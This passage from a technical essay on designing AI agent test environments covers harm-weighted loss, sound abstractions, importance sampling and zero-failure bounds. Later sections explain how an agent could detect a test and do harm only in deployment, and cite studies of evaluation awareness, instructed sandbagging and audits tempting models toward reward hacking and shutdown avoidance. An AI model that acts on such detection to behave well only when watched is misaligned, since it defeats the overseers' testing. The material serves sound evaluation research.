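after t steps, for every agent. With ε = 0.001, the gap could be as large as 9.5 percentage points after 100 steps and 63 after 1,000. To guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point over 100 steps, a tester needs an ε of about 0.0001. For a single agent, the total variation distance between the joint processes gives a limit that may be much tighter, provided the transcripts include the tester's record of harm.

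Measuring the gap directly would require knowing the probability of harm in deployment, which is what the test is supposed to estimate. A small gap can also be a coincidence. If a test environment assigns harm at random to 1% of deletions, the first agent in the table has a gap of zero. But if developers retrained that agent to check for backups, the test would show no improvement.

A tester can guard against this by choosing a set of agents, such as the current one and plausible variants of it, and measuring distortion as the largest absolute gap across them. This is close to value equivalence, with harm in place of reward. As in Arumugam and Van Roy's result, a smaller set never requires more bits, because removing agents cannot increase the largest gap. A set containing only the tested agent allows the most compression, but the tester then has to reassess the environment whenever the agent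 changes.

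## Measuring loss when the harm is rare

If a harm requires a rare condition, the gap in the probability of harm stays small even when the test environment omits that condition. Backups are missing in 1% of deployment episodes, so an environment that always provides one has a gap of at most one percentage point for any agent that leaves the backup system alone. If backups were missing in one episode in a million, the gap could not exceed 0.0001 percentage points, but an agent running a million episodes a day might still destroy a file every day.

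Any averaged measure of loss can stay low when a rare hazard is left out. If a hazard has probability p and omitting it adds at most c to the loss when it occurs, the average loss rises by at most p · c. A tester who accepts an average loss of D therefore accepts the removal of any single hazard with a probability below D/c. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe.

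A small average loss limits the worst-case loss only weakly. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) shows that if the rarest state has probability p_min, the loss in any state is at most the average loss divided by p_min, because each state contributes at least p_min times its own loss to the average. On the file server, the rarest states are a missing backup with busy traffic and one with quiet traffic, at 0.5% each. The 0.919-bit code averages 0.02 wrong flags per episode, so the bound is four wrong flags in any state, which is uninformative because there are only two flags. To guarantee at most 0.1 wrong flags in every state, the average would have to be 0.0005 or less. The bound does not cover states that never appear in the logs.

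### Counting a missed danger 1,000 times

Suppose the tester counts a wrong flag as 1,000 errors when the backup is actually missing and as one error otherwise. An environment that always provides a backup is wrong in 1% of episodes, so its average loss is now 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. One that never provides a backup is wrong in the other 99%, so its average loss is 0.99. The best environment that keeps no information about the flag therefore sets it to "missing" in every episode.

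The choice switches at a weight of 99, so the tester only needs to know whether the right weight is above or below that. Weights of 100, 1,000 and a million all lead to the same environment. But the switching point rises as the hazard gets rarer, and is about a million for a backup that is missing once in a million episodes.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the usual practice in safety testing, where testers assemble a set of adversarial prompts and score the responses for harm. Every prompt is an opportunity to do harm, unlike in ordinary use, so the raw score is a poor estimate of how often harm will occur. For example, if no test episode has a backup but only 1% of deployment episodes lack one, an agent that deletes a file in every episode does harm in 100% of tests and 1% of deployment episodes. An agent may also notice that danger is always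 present in tests and behave differently.

The weight also changes what the code stores first. With equal weights, the backup flag gets no bits until traffic has used 0.919 bits. With a weight of 1,000, it starts to get them after traffic has used about 0.00002 bits. A code that keeps 0.033 bits about the backup can show every missing backup while raising a false alarm in 10% of the episodes where the backup exists. With 0.061 bits, the false alarm rate falls to 1%.

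### Worst cases and tails

The tester could replace the weighted average with a limit on the largest loss, the probability of a large loss, or the average loss in the worst episodes. The table compares these measures for the backup flag alone. A missed danger counts as a loss of 1,000 in every row except the first.

| Measure | Always present | Always missing | Code with 0.033 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
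| Average, if every error costs 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Average | 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Largest cost | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a cost above 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost in the worst 5% of episodes | 200 | 1 | 1 |

The largest loss doesn't depend on probabilities, so a hazard counts in full however rare it is. The drawback is that making errors less frequent doesn't improve the score. The always-missing environment and the 0.033-bit code score the same, although the code produces about a tenth as many false alarms.

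A limit on the probability of a large loss is easy to state, but it lets the tester drop any hazard rarer than the limit. If losses above 1 are limited to 0.1% of episodes, the code must show at least 90% of the missing backups, but if the limit is 1%, it can omit them all. The measure also doesn't reflect how far a loss exceeds the threshold, so losing one file counts the same as losing the whole server.

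The last row is the conditional value at risk, which banks use to measure rare financial losses. It is the average loss in the worst share α of episodes. At α = 100% it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the largest loss. With the backup always present, a fifth of the worst 5% of episodes have a loss of 1,000 and the rest have none, so the average is 200. The measure multiplies the influence of a rare hazard by up to 1/α, here 20, but it doesn't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. If every error had a loss of 1, the measure would be 0.2 for the always-present environment and 1 for the always-missing one, and the tester would choose the always-present environment, which contains no danger. Conditional value at risk can therefore supplement unequal weights but not replace them.

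In a weighted average, many small improvements can offset one disaster. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, does not allow this for prohibited or irreversible harms, which it treats as unacceptable however small their expected value. For such harms, a tester needs a limit on the largest loss, or a guarantee that every error is on the side of caution.

### Errors in one direction only

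Formal verification proves properties of programs and circuits by covering every possible run instead of a sample. A sound abstraction allows every behaviour of the original, and possibly others. So if no run of the abstraction does harm, no run of the original can, but a harmful run of the abstraction may be a false alarm, since the original may not allow it.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) build sound abstractions by merging states in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*. One merged state can lead to another if at least one original state in the first can lead to one in the second. Their example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. To prove that the light always returns to red, a verifier might merge green and yellow into "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" can now lead to "go", and the abstraction allows a light that stays on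 "go" forever. The verifier would then report a spurious failure, since the real light can't do this.

Their method removes such false alarms automatically:

1. Build a coarse abstraction and check the requirement. If it holds, it also holds for the original.
2. If it fails, test whether the original could follow the failing run. If so, report a real fault.
3. If not, find the first point where the original could not follow, split a merged state there, and check again.

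Finding the smallest sufficient split is NP-hard, so the program uses a faster rule that may split more than necessary. After three refinements, the program found a subtle error in a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches. Two versions of a standard verifier could not handle the same design.

Suppose a sound abstraction of the file server omits the backup flag, so that a backup may or may not exist at any moment. A careful agent checks, sees a backup and deletes the file. The abstraction doesn't record what the agent saw, so it also allows a run in which the backup is missing when the agent deletes the file. The verifier therefore reports harm that the agent never causes. Splitting the merged state into one with a backup and one without removes the false alarm. The proof would have succeeded without the flag for an agent that never deletes anything, so which details the abstraction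 must keep depends on the agent.

The always-missing environment is cautious but not sound. It leaves out every episode that has a backup, so it would not detect an agent that looks for the backup and deletes that too.

Clarke and colleagues' soundness guarantee covers requirements on every run, such as "no run destroys a file", but not claims that some run is possible, such as "the agent can finish the task". A sound abstraction is also useless if it allows too much, since a verifier would fail every car if the other drivers could do anything at all. Refinement also has to respond to dangerous runs. In Rosas's adaptive method, which is meant for planning, the agent moves to a finer abstraction once its learning error has fallen to the size of the error from the abstraction, and a single dangerous run need not trigger that change.

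*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes applying this reasoning to AI in general by combining a world model, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee. The world model should cover all effects relevant to safety and, if feasible, overestimate the range of what could happen. People are too complex to predict, so the model can specify a set of possible behaviours for them, and the verifier has to check the agent against each one.

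Rosas and colleagues mention such guarantees as one use for their compressed world models. But soundness is weaker than their condition of perfect reconstruction, because the small model only has to include everything the original can do. This permits much smaller models but leads to false alarms.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. An agent that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same expression as in the overlap argument for the simulation lemma. They place trained black-box simulators near the bottom of their scale of world models, and models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws near the top. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes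 an intermediate approach in which agents learn models from data, but in a form that a verifier can analyse and with a measurable abstraction error.

### Reweighting a test full of danger

A test in which danger is common can still give the right frequency of harm if the tester corrects for having changed the scenarios. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in deployment and q(x) its probability in the test. Importance sampling multiplies each result by P(x)/q(x):

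P(harm) = Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · P(harm | x), summed over scenarios.

The q(x) cancels, so the estimate is right on average as long as q(x) is above zero for every scenario that can occur in deployment and lead to harm.

A test server whose backup is always missing meets this condition, since a deletion does no harm when there is a backup. Each harmful test counts as 0.01 of a harmful episode, because the backup is missing in 1% of deployment episodes. Suppose an agent deletes a file in 10% of episodes, whether or not there is a backup, so that it does harm in 0.1% of deployment episodes. Estimating this rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about 100,000 ordinary episodes, but only 900 with the backup always missing. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of this test from deployment is infinite, but that does not affect the estimate.

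*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to driving. US drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles on average, so a simulation of normal traffic consists almost entirely of uneventful driving. Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to control the vehicles around the one being tested. These mostly follow patterns from recorded traffic, but at selected moments one chosen vehicle may cut in or make another hostile manoeuvre, with a probability the network has learned.

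Restricting interference to a few moments is essential because the weight of an episode is the product of the ratios P/q for every manoeuvre in it, and the variance of such products can grow exponentially with the number of factors. Where a vehicle drives normally, the ratio is 1, so it adds no variance. Training rewards the network for keeping the variance of the final estimate low rather than for causing many crashes. It also skips states in which no crash is near, which removed 99.8% of the steps in the basic highway experiment.

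In that experiment, the car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.32% of the modified tests, about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After reweighting, the total crash rate and the rate for each type of crash matched those from normal traffic, within the precision of the tests. Estimating the rate to within about 30% took 91,000 tests on average instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, it took about 940 times fewer.

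Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one to reach a precision that takes more than 20 million tests for each in normal traffic, which makes the method about 100,000 times faster.

These estimates are unbiased relative to the simulation of normal traffic that supplies P(x). If that simulation misrepresents how real drivers behave, the reweighted estimates will contain the same error. The experiments also varied only road layout and other vehicles, so they provide no evidence about crashes caused by fog or ice.

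A poor choice of q can make a test look more productive while making its estimate worse. When Feng and colleagues let the network learn from traffic it was controlling, crashes became much more frequent during training, but the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains the general problem. If q gives too little probability to some route to harm, the few samples that take that route get very large weights, and the estimate becomes erratic or collapses.

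Suppose an agent on the file server deletes a file in every episode, backups are always missing in the test, and traffic is busy in only 0.1% of tests instead of half. With 500 tests, there is a 61% chance that none is busy, in which case the tester would estimate the rate of harm at 0.5%, half its true value. A single busy test would raise the estimate to 1.5%.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends the approach by adjusting the hostile traffic when the tested car differs from the one used to design the test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) extended it to language models, changing the agent instead of its environment. They made the models more harmful by altering their internal activations, collected responses, and weighted each by how likely the original model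 was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate the probability of harm when it was about 1 in 10,000.

Rare harms are easy to miss when testers check only a model's most likely response. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests, and its most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of them. After 10,000 responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. But rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk in deployment. The method, which samples from an altered model, also needs the probability of each response, which outside testers may not have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that samples from the original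 model instead, focusing on the more informative partial responses.

Testers can also search directly for failures without reweighting. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that such a search may find failures too improbable to occur in practice and miss others outside the area searched. It instead proposes running a modest number of ordinary queries and extrapolating from the riskiest ones to the scale of deployment, assuming that future queries resemble past ones.

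### What a test without failures can establish

If an agent does harm with probability p in each of n independent runs, the probability of no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. According to *R-BED*, 29 runs without a failure put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1% and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once per million miles takes three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one million safe miles would show that the rate is probably below that level, but a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million without any.

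*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) encountered this limit when it required robot skills to complete 100 episodes without a safety abort. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% passes this test 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% passes 5% of the time. The test can also be too strict. One skill failed because of a single abort, but further trials on 300 new layouts suggested that the abort was bad luck.

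Repeated runs of the same task provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) found no violations of one rule in 456 runs covering 114 tasks. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on the violation rate would be 0.66%. But runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and treating the 114 tasks as the independent units raises the limit to 2.6%.

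Kaur asks how well a clean result, meaning a test in which no harm appears, distinguishes a more dangerous model from a safer one. With 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, a model that does harm 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of a clean result. A model that does harm half as often has a 77% chance, so the result hardly separates them. For harm rates well below 1 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts would not separate them. Kaur proposes using procedures that succeed often against unsafe models and seldom against safe ones, because a few such trials can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts.

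Making the dangerous situation common in tests has a similar effect. If an agent does no harm in 300 independent episodes with the backup always missing, its rate of harm in that situation is at most 1%. Since backups are missing in 1% of deployment episodes, its rate of harm in deployment is at most 0.01%. Testers would need 30,000 ordinary episodes without harm to get the same bound. They also have to know how often backups are missing in deployment, because if the true figure is 2%, the bound doubles.

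More runs cannot make up for errors in the test environment. The rate of harm in deployment is at most the bound from the test plus the gap between the test and deployment environments. A per-step error of 0.001 allows a gap of up to 9.5 percentage points over 100 steps. After 3,000 clean runs, the tester can guarantee a rate of at most 9.6% in deployment, and a million more clean runs would lower that bound only to 9.5%.

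## Whether the agent can detect the simplification

A test environment can contain every hazard at the right frequency and still mislead the tester if the agent recognises the test and behaves better because of it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to psychology studies in which people act differently because they know the conditions of the test. Evaluation awareness is an agent's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. Detectability is a property of the pair of environments, and measures how well an agent could tell them apart using what it observes. A simulated office in which every customer has the same surname may preserve all values and all hazards, yet an agent could detect the simulation from the first page it reads.

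### From detection to harm

What an agent does depends only on what it has observed and on its own state, meaning its weights, its memory and any random choices it makes. Once the agent is fixed, the test environment and deployment each give a probability distribution over whole interactions. Suppose the tester adds to each interaction a record of whether harm occurred, using the same rule in both settings. Harm is then an event in both distributions, and no event's probability can differ by more than the total variation distance. Therefore

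|gap(π)| ≤ total variation distance between π's interactions in deployment and in the test.

Without that record, the limit would not cover harms that the agent never observes, such as the loss of a stranger's files.

An agent can also come close to this limit. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) states that some event always has probabilities that differ by the full distance. An agent could watch for a while, then do harm only if its observations are more probable in deployment than in the test. If it can do harm whenever it chooses, the gap equals the distance between the deployment and test distributions of those observations. On the file server that always has a backup in tests, an agent that deletes files only when it finds no backup produces such a gap without considering whether it is being tested. It does harm in 1% of deployment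 episodes and in none of the tests, so the gap is 0.01, which equals the distance.

Total variation distance also measures how detectable the simplification is. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, gives the best possible observer's success rate at telling two equally likely sources apart as one half plus half the total variation distance between them. At a distance of 0.01, that observer is right 50.5% of the time.

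An agent can also choose its actions to expose a test, like the robot that reads a lock's code and enters it. *Coupling of Random Systems*, by Lanzenberger and Maurer, defines a distance that allows for this. In their field, cryptography, a "system" is a set of output probabilities given inputs, much like an interface. Fixing all of a system's random choices in advance makes it a random draw from a collection of deterministic systems. Lanzenberger and Maurer proved that two systems can be drawn together so that they are identical with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the advantage of the best detector, even if it chooses each input based on earlier outputs. By this measure, the distance between the jammed lock and the working one is 1 instead of 0.01.

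A distance of 0.01 thus means that the test environment and deployment could be the same in 99% of episodes, whatever the agent does. The other 1% is unconstrained, so this distance cannot rule out harms with a probability of 0.0001. An agent that never does harm in the test could do harm in one deployment episode in 10,000, or in one in 100. At a million episodes a day, that is between 100 and 10,000 harmful episodes. To cover rare harms, a tester needs either a far smaller distance or a limit on how many times more probable any interaction can be in deployment than in the test. If that limit is two, the probability of harm can at most double.

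Only a distance of zero, the case that Rosas and colleagues studied, removes the problem entirely.

### How evidence accumulates

Small differences add up over a long interaction. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.001 nats at each step and the steps are independent, it is 0.2 nats after 200 steps and 2 nats after 2,000. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to 0.32 after 200 steps. After 2,000 steps its limit is 1, which is no limit at all. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality from that point on:

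total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)), with the divergence D in nats.

This gives 0.93 after 2,000 steps, so a detector could still be right more than 96% of the time.

How much of the divergence between test and deployment an agent can use depends on the kind of flaw. The test server might respond slowly to 52.2% of requests, compared with 50% in deployment. Or it might show an error code that never appears in deployment, with a probability of 0.1% at each step. Each flaw produces a divergence of about 0.001 nats per step.

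| Steps | Pinsker limit | Bretagnolle-Huber limit | Distance from slow responses | Distance from the error code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

An agent has to see the error code only once to exploit it, but to exploit the slow responses it has to keep a count over thousands of requests and know the true rate. According to *Sublinear bounds on the distinguishing advantage for multiple samples* (2020), the distance after n independent samples is at most n times the distance for one, and sometimes grows that fast. For the error code, the distance is close to this limit at first, at 0.18 after 200 steps compared with a maximum of 0.2.

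A tester can use Pinsker's inequality to set a divergence budget for each step. Over n steps, a divergence of at most 2δ²/n nats per step keeps the distance within δ. For a distance of 0.01 over 2,000 steps, the budget is one ten-millionth of a nat per step.

### When danger gives the test away

In the file-server test where the backup is always missing, a single look gives the agent strong evidence that it is in a test. The agent finds no backup with probability 1 in the test and 0.01 in deployment, so if it starts at even odds, the look raises its probability of being in a test to 99%. An agent that expects only one episode in 1,000 to be a test would end at 9%. A test server that always has a backup is nearly undetectable, because finding the backup raises the probability only from 50% to 50.3%, but it contains no danger.

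This kind of detection doesn't necessarily make a reweighted estimate wrong. If the agent suspects a test whenever it finds no backup, and therefore deletes nothing, it will also delete nothing in the 1% of deployment episodes without a backup, because it sees the same thing there. Its rate of harm when the backup is missing is then the same in both settings, which is all that importance sampling requires.

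The estimate fails if the agent remembers earlier episodes. In deployment, the probability of five missing backups in a row is one in ten billion, so an agent that becomes careful after the fifth is careful only in tests. Clearing the agent's memory between episodes prevents this. But the agent can still recognize a test by something that never appears in deployment, such as a made-up web address, and be careful only then.

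### Realism as a third quantity

Rate-distortion codes can make a test environment easier to detect, because they tend to replace uncertain details with typical ones. Compressed images become blurry for the same reason. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added a limit on how far the distribution of reconstructions may be from the distribution of originals. Their rate-distortion-perception function is

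R(D, P) is the minimum of I(X; Z) over all p(z | x) for which the average distortion is at most D and the distance between the distributions of X and Z is at most P.

They proved that a strict limit on P generally requires more bits, more distortion or both. Their solution for a two-valued source, with total variation as the distance, applies directly to the backup flag:

| Bits about the backup | What the test environment shows | Wrong flags | Distance |
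|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A backup in every episode | 1% | 0.01 |
| 0 | No backup in a random 1% of episodes | 1.98% | 0 |
| 0.025 | No backup in 1% of episodes, half of them the right ones | 1% | 0 |
| 0.081 | The true flag | 0% | 0 |

The environment with random flags has about twice the distortion of the one that always has a backup, but it is much better for estimating how often an agent does harm. The agent finds missing backups as often as it would in deployment, so the gap is zero. Wrong flags matter only to a tester who wants to replay particular recorded episodes. The random flags work here because whether a backup exists is independent of traffic. If backups tended to go missing when traffic was busy, the simulator would have to reproduce that correlation too.

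Blau and Michaeli proved that, for squared error, perfect realism at most doubles the average distortion and needs no extra bits. To minimise squared error, the decoder outputs the average of all the originals compatible with the stored description. To be realistic, it instead picks one of them at random. The original and the random pick are then independent draws from the same distribution, so their average squared difference is twice the variance, which is twice the error from outputting the average.

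How much the error increases depends on what has to look real. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) gives formulas for a normally distributed quantity. With 1 bit per value and no realism requirement, the smallest squared error is 25% of the variance. It rises to about 27% if each value only has to have the right distribution by itself, and to exactly 50% if whole sequences have to be realistic and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers.

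The factor of two may not carry over to the distortion measures that matter for safety. It holds when all wrong flags count equally, but not when a missed danger counts as 1,000 errors. The always-missing environment then has an average loss of 0.99, while random flags at the right frequency have a loss of 9.91, about ten times as much. The theory also assumes that nothing influences the source, whereas an agent's actions change what it sees next.

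Realism changes which details a code keeps. Reverse water-filling gives no bits to quantities with little variance, but Chen and Khisti report that every normally distributed quantity gets some under an active realism limit. The server example shows a similar effect. When the ordinary code gets 5% of traffic flags wrong, it stores nothing about the backup. With errors weighted the same against bits, a code that must show missing backups at the right frequency stores 0.033 bits about them and puts 60% of them in the right episodes.

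An agent that remembers earlier steps can compare them with later ones. Chen and Khisti describe a similar trade-off in video compression. If each frame only has to look real by itself, the decoder can correct its mistakes, but consecutive frames may not fit together. If all the frames so far have to look real together, the video is more consistent, but an early mistake persists. In a simulated folder, the equivalent choice is between a file that changes for no reason and a file that stays wrong. The persistent error is harder for an agent to detect, but it may make the rest of the episode differ more from the recording.

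### How strong a detector to assume

Total variation assumes a detector that knows both distributions perfectly. Theis argues that this asks for more than most uses require, because a real observer sees only one example or a few. As an alternative, Theis proposes a "universal critic", which scores an example x by

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x),

where P is the distribution of real examples and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The score is high when x is improbable as a real example and has a much simpler explanation. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses is improbable, but 1,000 heads also has a very short description. On the file server, 20 missing backups in a row have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and "always missing" describes them in a few words.

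A critic that sees several examples at once does better. For B independent examples from a simulator, Theis shows that the average score per example is at least

D − (1/B) · (bits needed to describe the simulator),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(Q ‖ P), with Q the simulator's distribution and P again that of real examples. If D is 0.1 bits per episode and the description takes 1,000 bits, this guarantee becomes positive only after 10,000 episodes. An agent that read about the test environment during training needs a far shorter description, because it can refer to something it already knows. Publishing a test can therefore make it easier to detect without changing anything in it.

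No program can compute K(x), so the universal critic is a theoretical ideal, but it is still useful for studying the trade-off between realism and compression. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) requires reconstructions to satisfy such a critic. A weaker rule that checks only the frequency of each symbol would accept 101010… as a series of fair coin tosses. The universal critic also checks properties such as the longest run of heads, which is about ten in 1,000 tosses. People who invent "random" sequences make the runs too short, and a tester who writes a simulated server log by hand may make the same mistake.

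Even so, Hamdi and colleagues proved that a fixed code can satisfy the critic at the lowest possible rate, without shared random numbers, unless the critic sees a batch of outputs whose size grows exponentially with the length of each output. By analogy, a fixed library of realistic episodes may be good enough for an agent that sees only a few of them. If the library holds a million episodes, an agent that remembers everything has an even chance of seeing a repeat after about 1,200 episodes.

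An agent combined with the tester's record of harm acts as a detector that answers "deployment" whenever harm occurs. So if harm is easy to recognise from the record, and no detector with the agent's memory and computing power has an advantage above ε, the gap cannot exceed ε. The tester will find it hard to show that no detector exceeds this limit, because failing to build one proves little.

### What a capable agent must know

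To judge whether an observation would be unusual in deployment, an agent needs some model of deployment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a world model (their own predictions of what happens next), in the sense that someone could reconstruct it from their choices. In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, such as "at most k of the next n updates fail" and "more than k fail". Its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and varying k gives an estimate of the failure rate.

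If the agent's success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible on all goals with up to n stages, the error in the estimate of a transition probability p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the agent's estimate of an event with a true probability of 50% is off by at most 7.5 percentage points. The agent therefore need not know the rate of slow responses well enough to notice a change from 50% to 52.2%. Guaranteeing an error of no more than 2.2 points would require goals with more than 1,100 stages. For an event with a probability of 1%, the error can be 1.5 points, so the agent need not know that the event ever happens. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with immediate results needs no model.

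These results establish only what the agent must know, and it may know much more. They also rest on strong assumptions. Richens and colleagues assumed a fully observed environment in which every state can be reached from every other, which excludes permanent damage such as losing the only copy of a file.

Later work dropped the requirement of full observation. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers agents that do well on average instead of on every goal. If the tasks depend on predicting what follows different histories, such agents need a memory that distinguishes those histories. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never depend on. An agent whose goals never depend on whether it is in a test may therefore have no reason to learn the signs of one, though training on text could teach it those signs anyway.

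*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original result to stochastic agents that cannot see the whole state. The goals still refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world. This gives little assurance that an agent will fail to detect the simplification, because the signs of a test are themselves observations.

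The theorems support assuming a stronger detector as agents become capable of longer tasks, but they do not justify assuming the perfect detector implied by total variation. They also do not establish that an agent decides whether it is in a test by comparing its observations with its model.

### Detection without a change in behaviour

Current models have a limited ability to detect tests, and the cues they use vary with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the stated reasons were about format or artificial-looking details, such as multiple-choice options and mock websites. In the largest models, that share fell to about 60%, while the share based on recalling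 known benchmarks or reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%. Stated reasons may not reflect how a model actually classifies a prompt, but an analysis of two of the models was consistent with them. In the smaller model, 5% of the words and symbols accounted for about 70% of the signal for "test", compared with about 45% in the larger one.

Rewriting a few phrases may hide a test from a small model better than correcting the statistics of a thousand steps. Total variation would rank these fixes very differently, because it counts every difference that any detector could use.

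An agent may also detect a test and behave no differently. Nguyen and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using a linear probe, a direction in the model's internal activity that separates two kinds of input. Their chosen probe scored a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt about 82% of the time, so the model contained information about whether it was in a test. They then told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Pushing its internal activity along the probe's direction had almost no effect on this behavior, recovering less than 5% of the lost accuracy.

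This is weak evidence that detection is harmless. The model underperformed because of an instruction, so its own suspicions may have had little effect, and the probe may have found a direction that the model does not use. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, so the model's behaviour did depend on the prompt's description of its situation.

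## Evidence from tests of language-model agents

Making a whole test environment realistic takes more work than rewording a prompt, and several studies from 2026 measured what that work achieves. Most of them used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, tests another, the target. A researcher writes a seed instruction that outlines a situation. The auditor then writes the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), plays the user and makes up the result of every tool call, including the files in any folder the target lists.

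A language model can simulate almost any workplace without real servers or real victims, but the details it invents can reveal the simulation. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that without enough guidance, the simulating model, called the auditor, may supply suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results or behave unlike a real user.

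### A score for realism

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured these traces with the realism win rate. A judge model receives one transcript from an audit and one from a real session, and has to identify the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs it gets wrong, so at 50% the judge does no better than chance.

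They ran ten audits of each of five scenarios that tempted the target to reward-hack, meaning to pass a check by a trick instead of doing the work. The target had to make a program pass an impossible test and was told not to change any tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, acted as auditor, target and judge. The real sessions were 25 of Kissane's own with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

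The win rate averaged 4.6% when the auditor invented everything and 32.8% when it could copy from a hand-picked library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Codebases only loosely related to the task worked almost as well, although the auditor was more likely to ignore them and write its own.

The win rate also sets a minimum for the total variation distance d between test and deployment transcripts. Suppose a judge gives every transcript a suspicion score and picks the higher of the two. Take a real transcript whose score a fraction f of real transcripts exceed. By the definition of total variation, at most a fraction f + d of the audits can exceed it. Averaging over f, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, gives a success rate of at most 1 − (1 − d)²/2. A judge with a win rate of w is right in 1 − w of the pairs, so

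d ≥ 1 − √(2w).

The distance is therefore at least 0.70 for the invented environments and at least 0.19 for those built from real materials. A better judge might find a larger distance for either. Even at exactly 0.19, an agent's rate of harm could differ by 19 percentage points between test and deployment. These estimates rest on one person's 25 sessions, and part of the distance comes from the tasks, since ordinary coding work seldom includes an impossible test.

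### When the task gives the test away

Real materials helped much less in a more dramatic scenario, where the target received alerts that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Kissane and colleagues compared these audits with 30 real transcripts: ten coding sessions, and, from the public chat-log collection WildChat, ten harmful requests and ten conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. With the library alone, the win rate was near zero. Rewriting the seed instruction to make the story more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

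When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other, the judge, Sonnet 4.5, most often mistook harmful requests from real users for tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. Because the judge relies too heavily on harmful requests as a sign of testing, a low win rate may partly reflect its bias about what deployment looks like.

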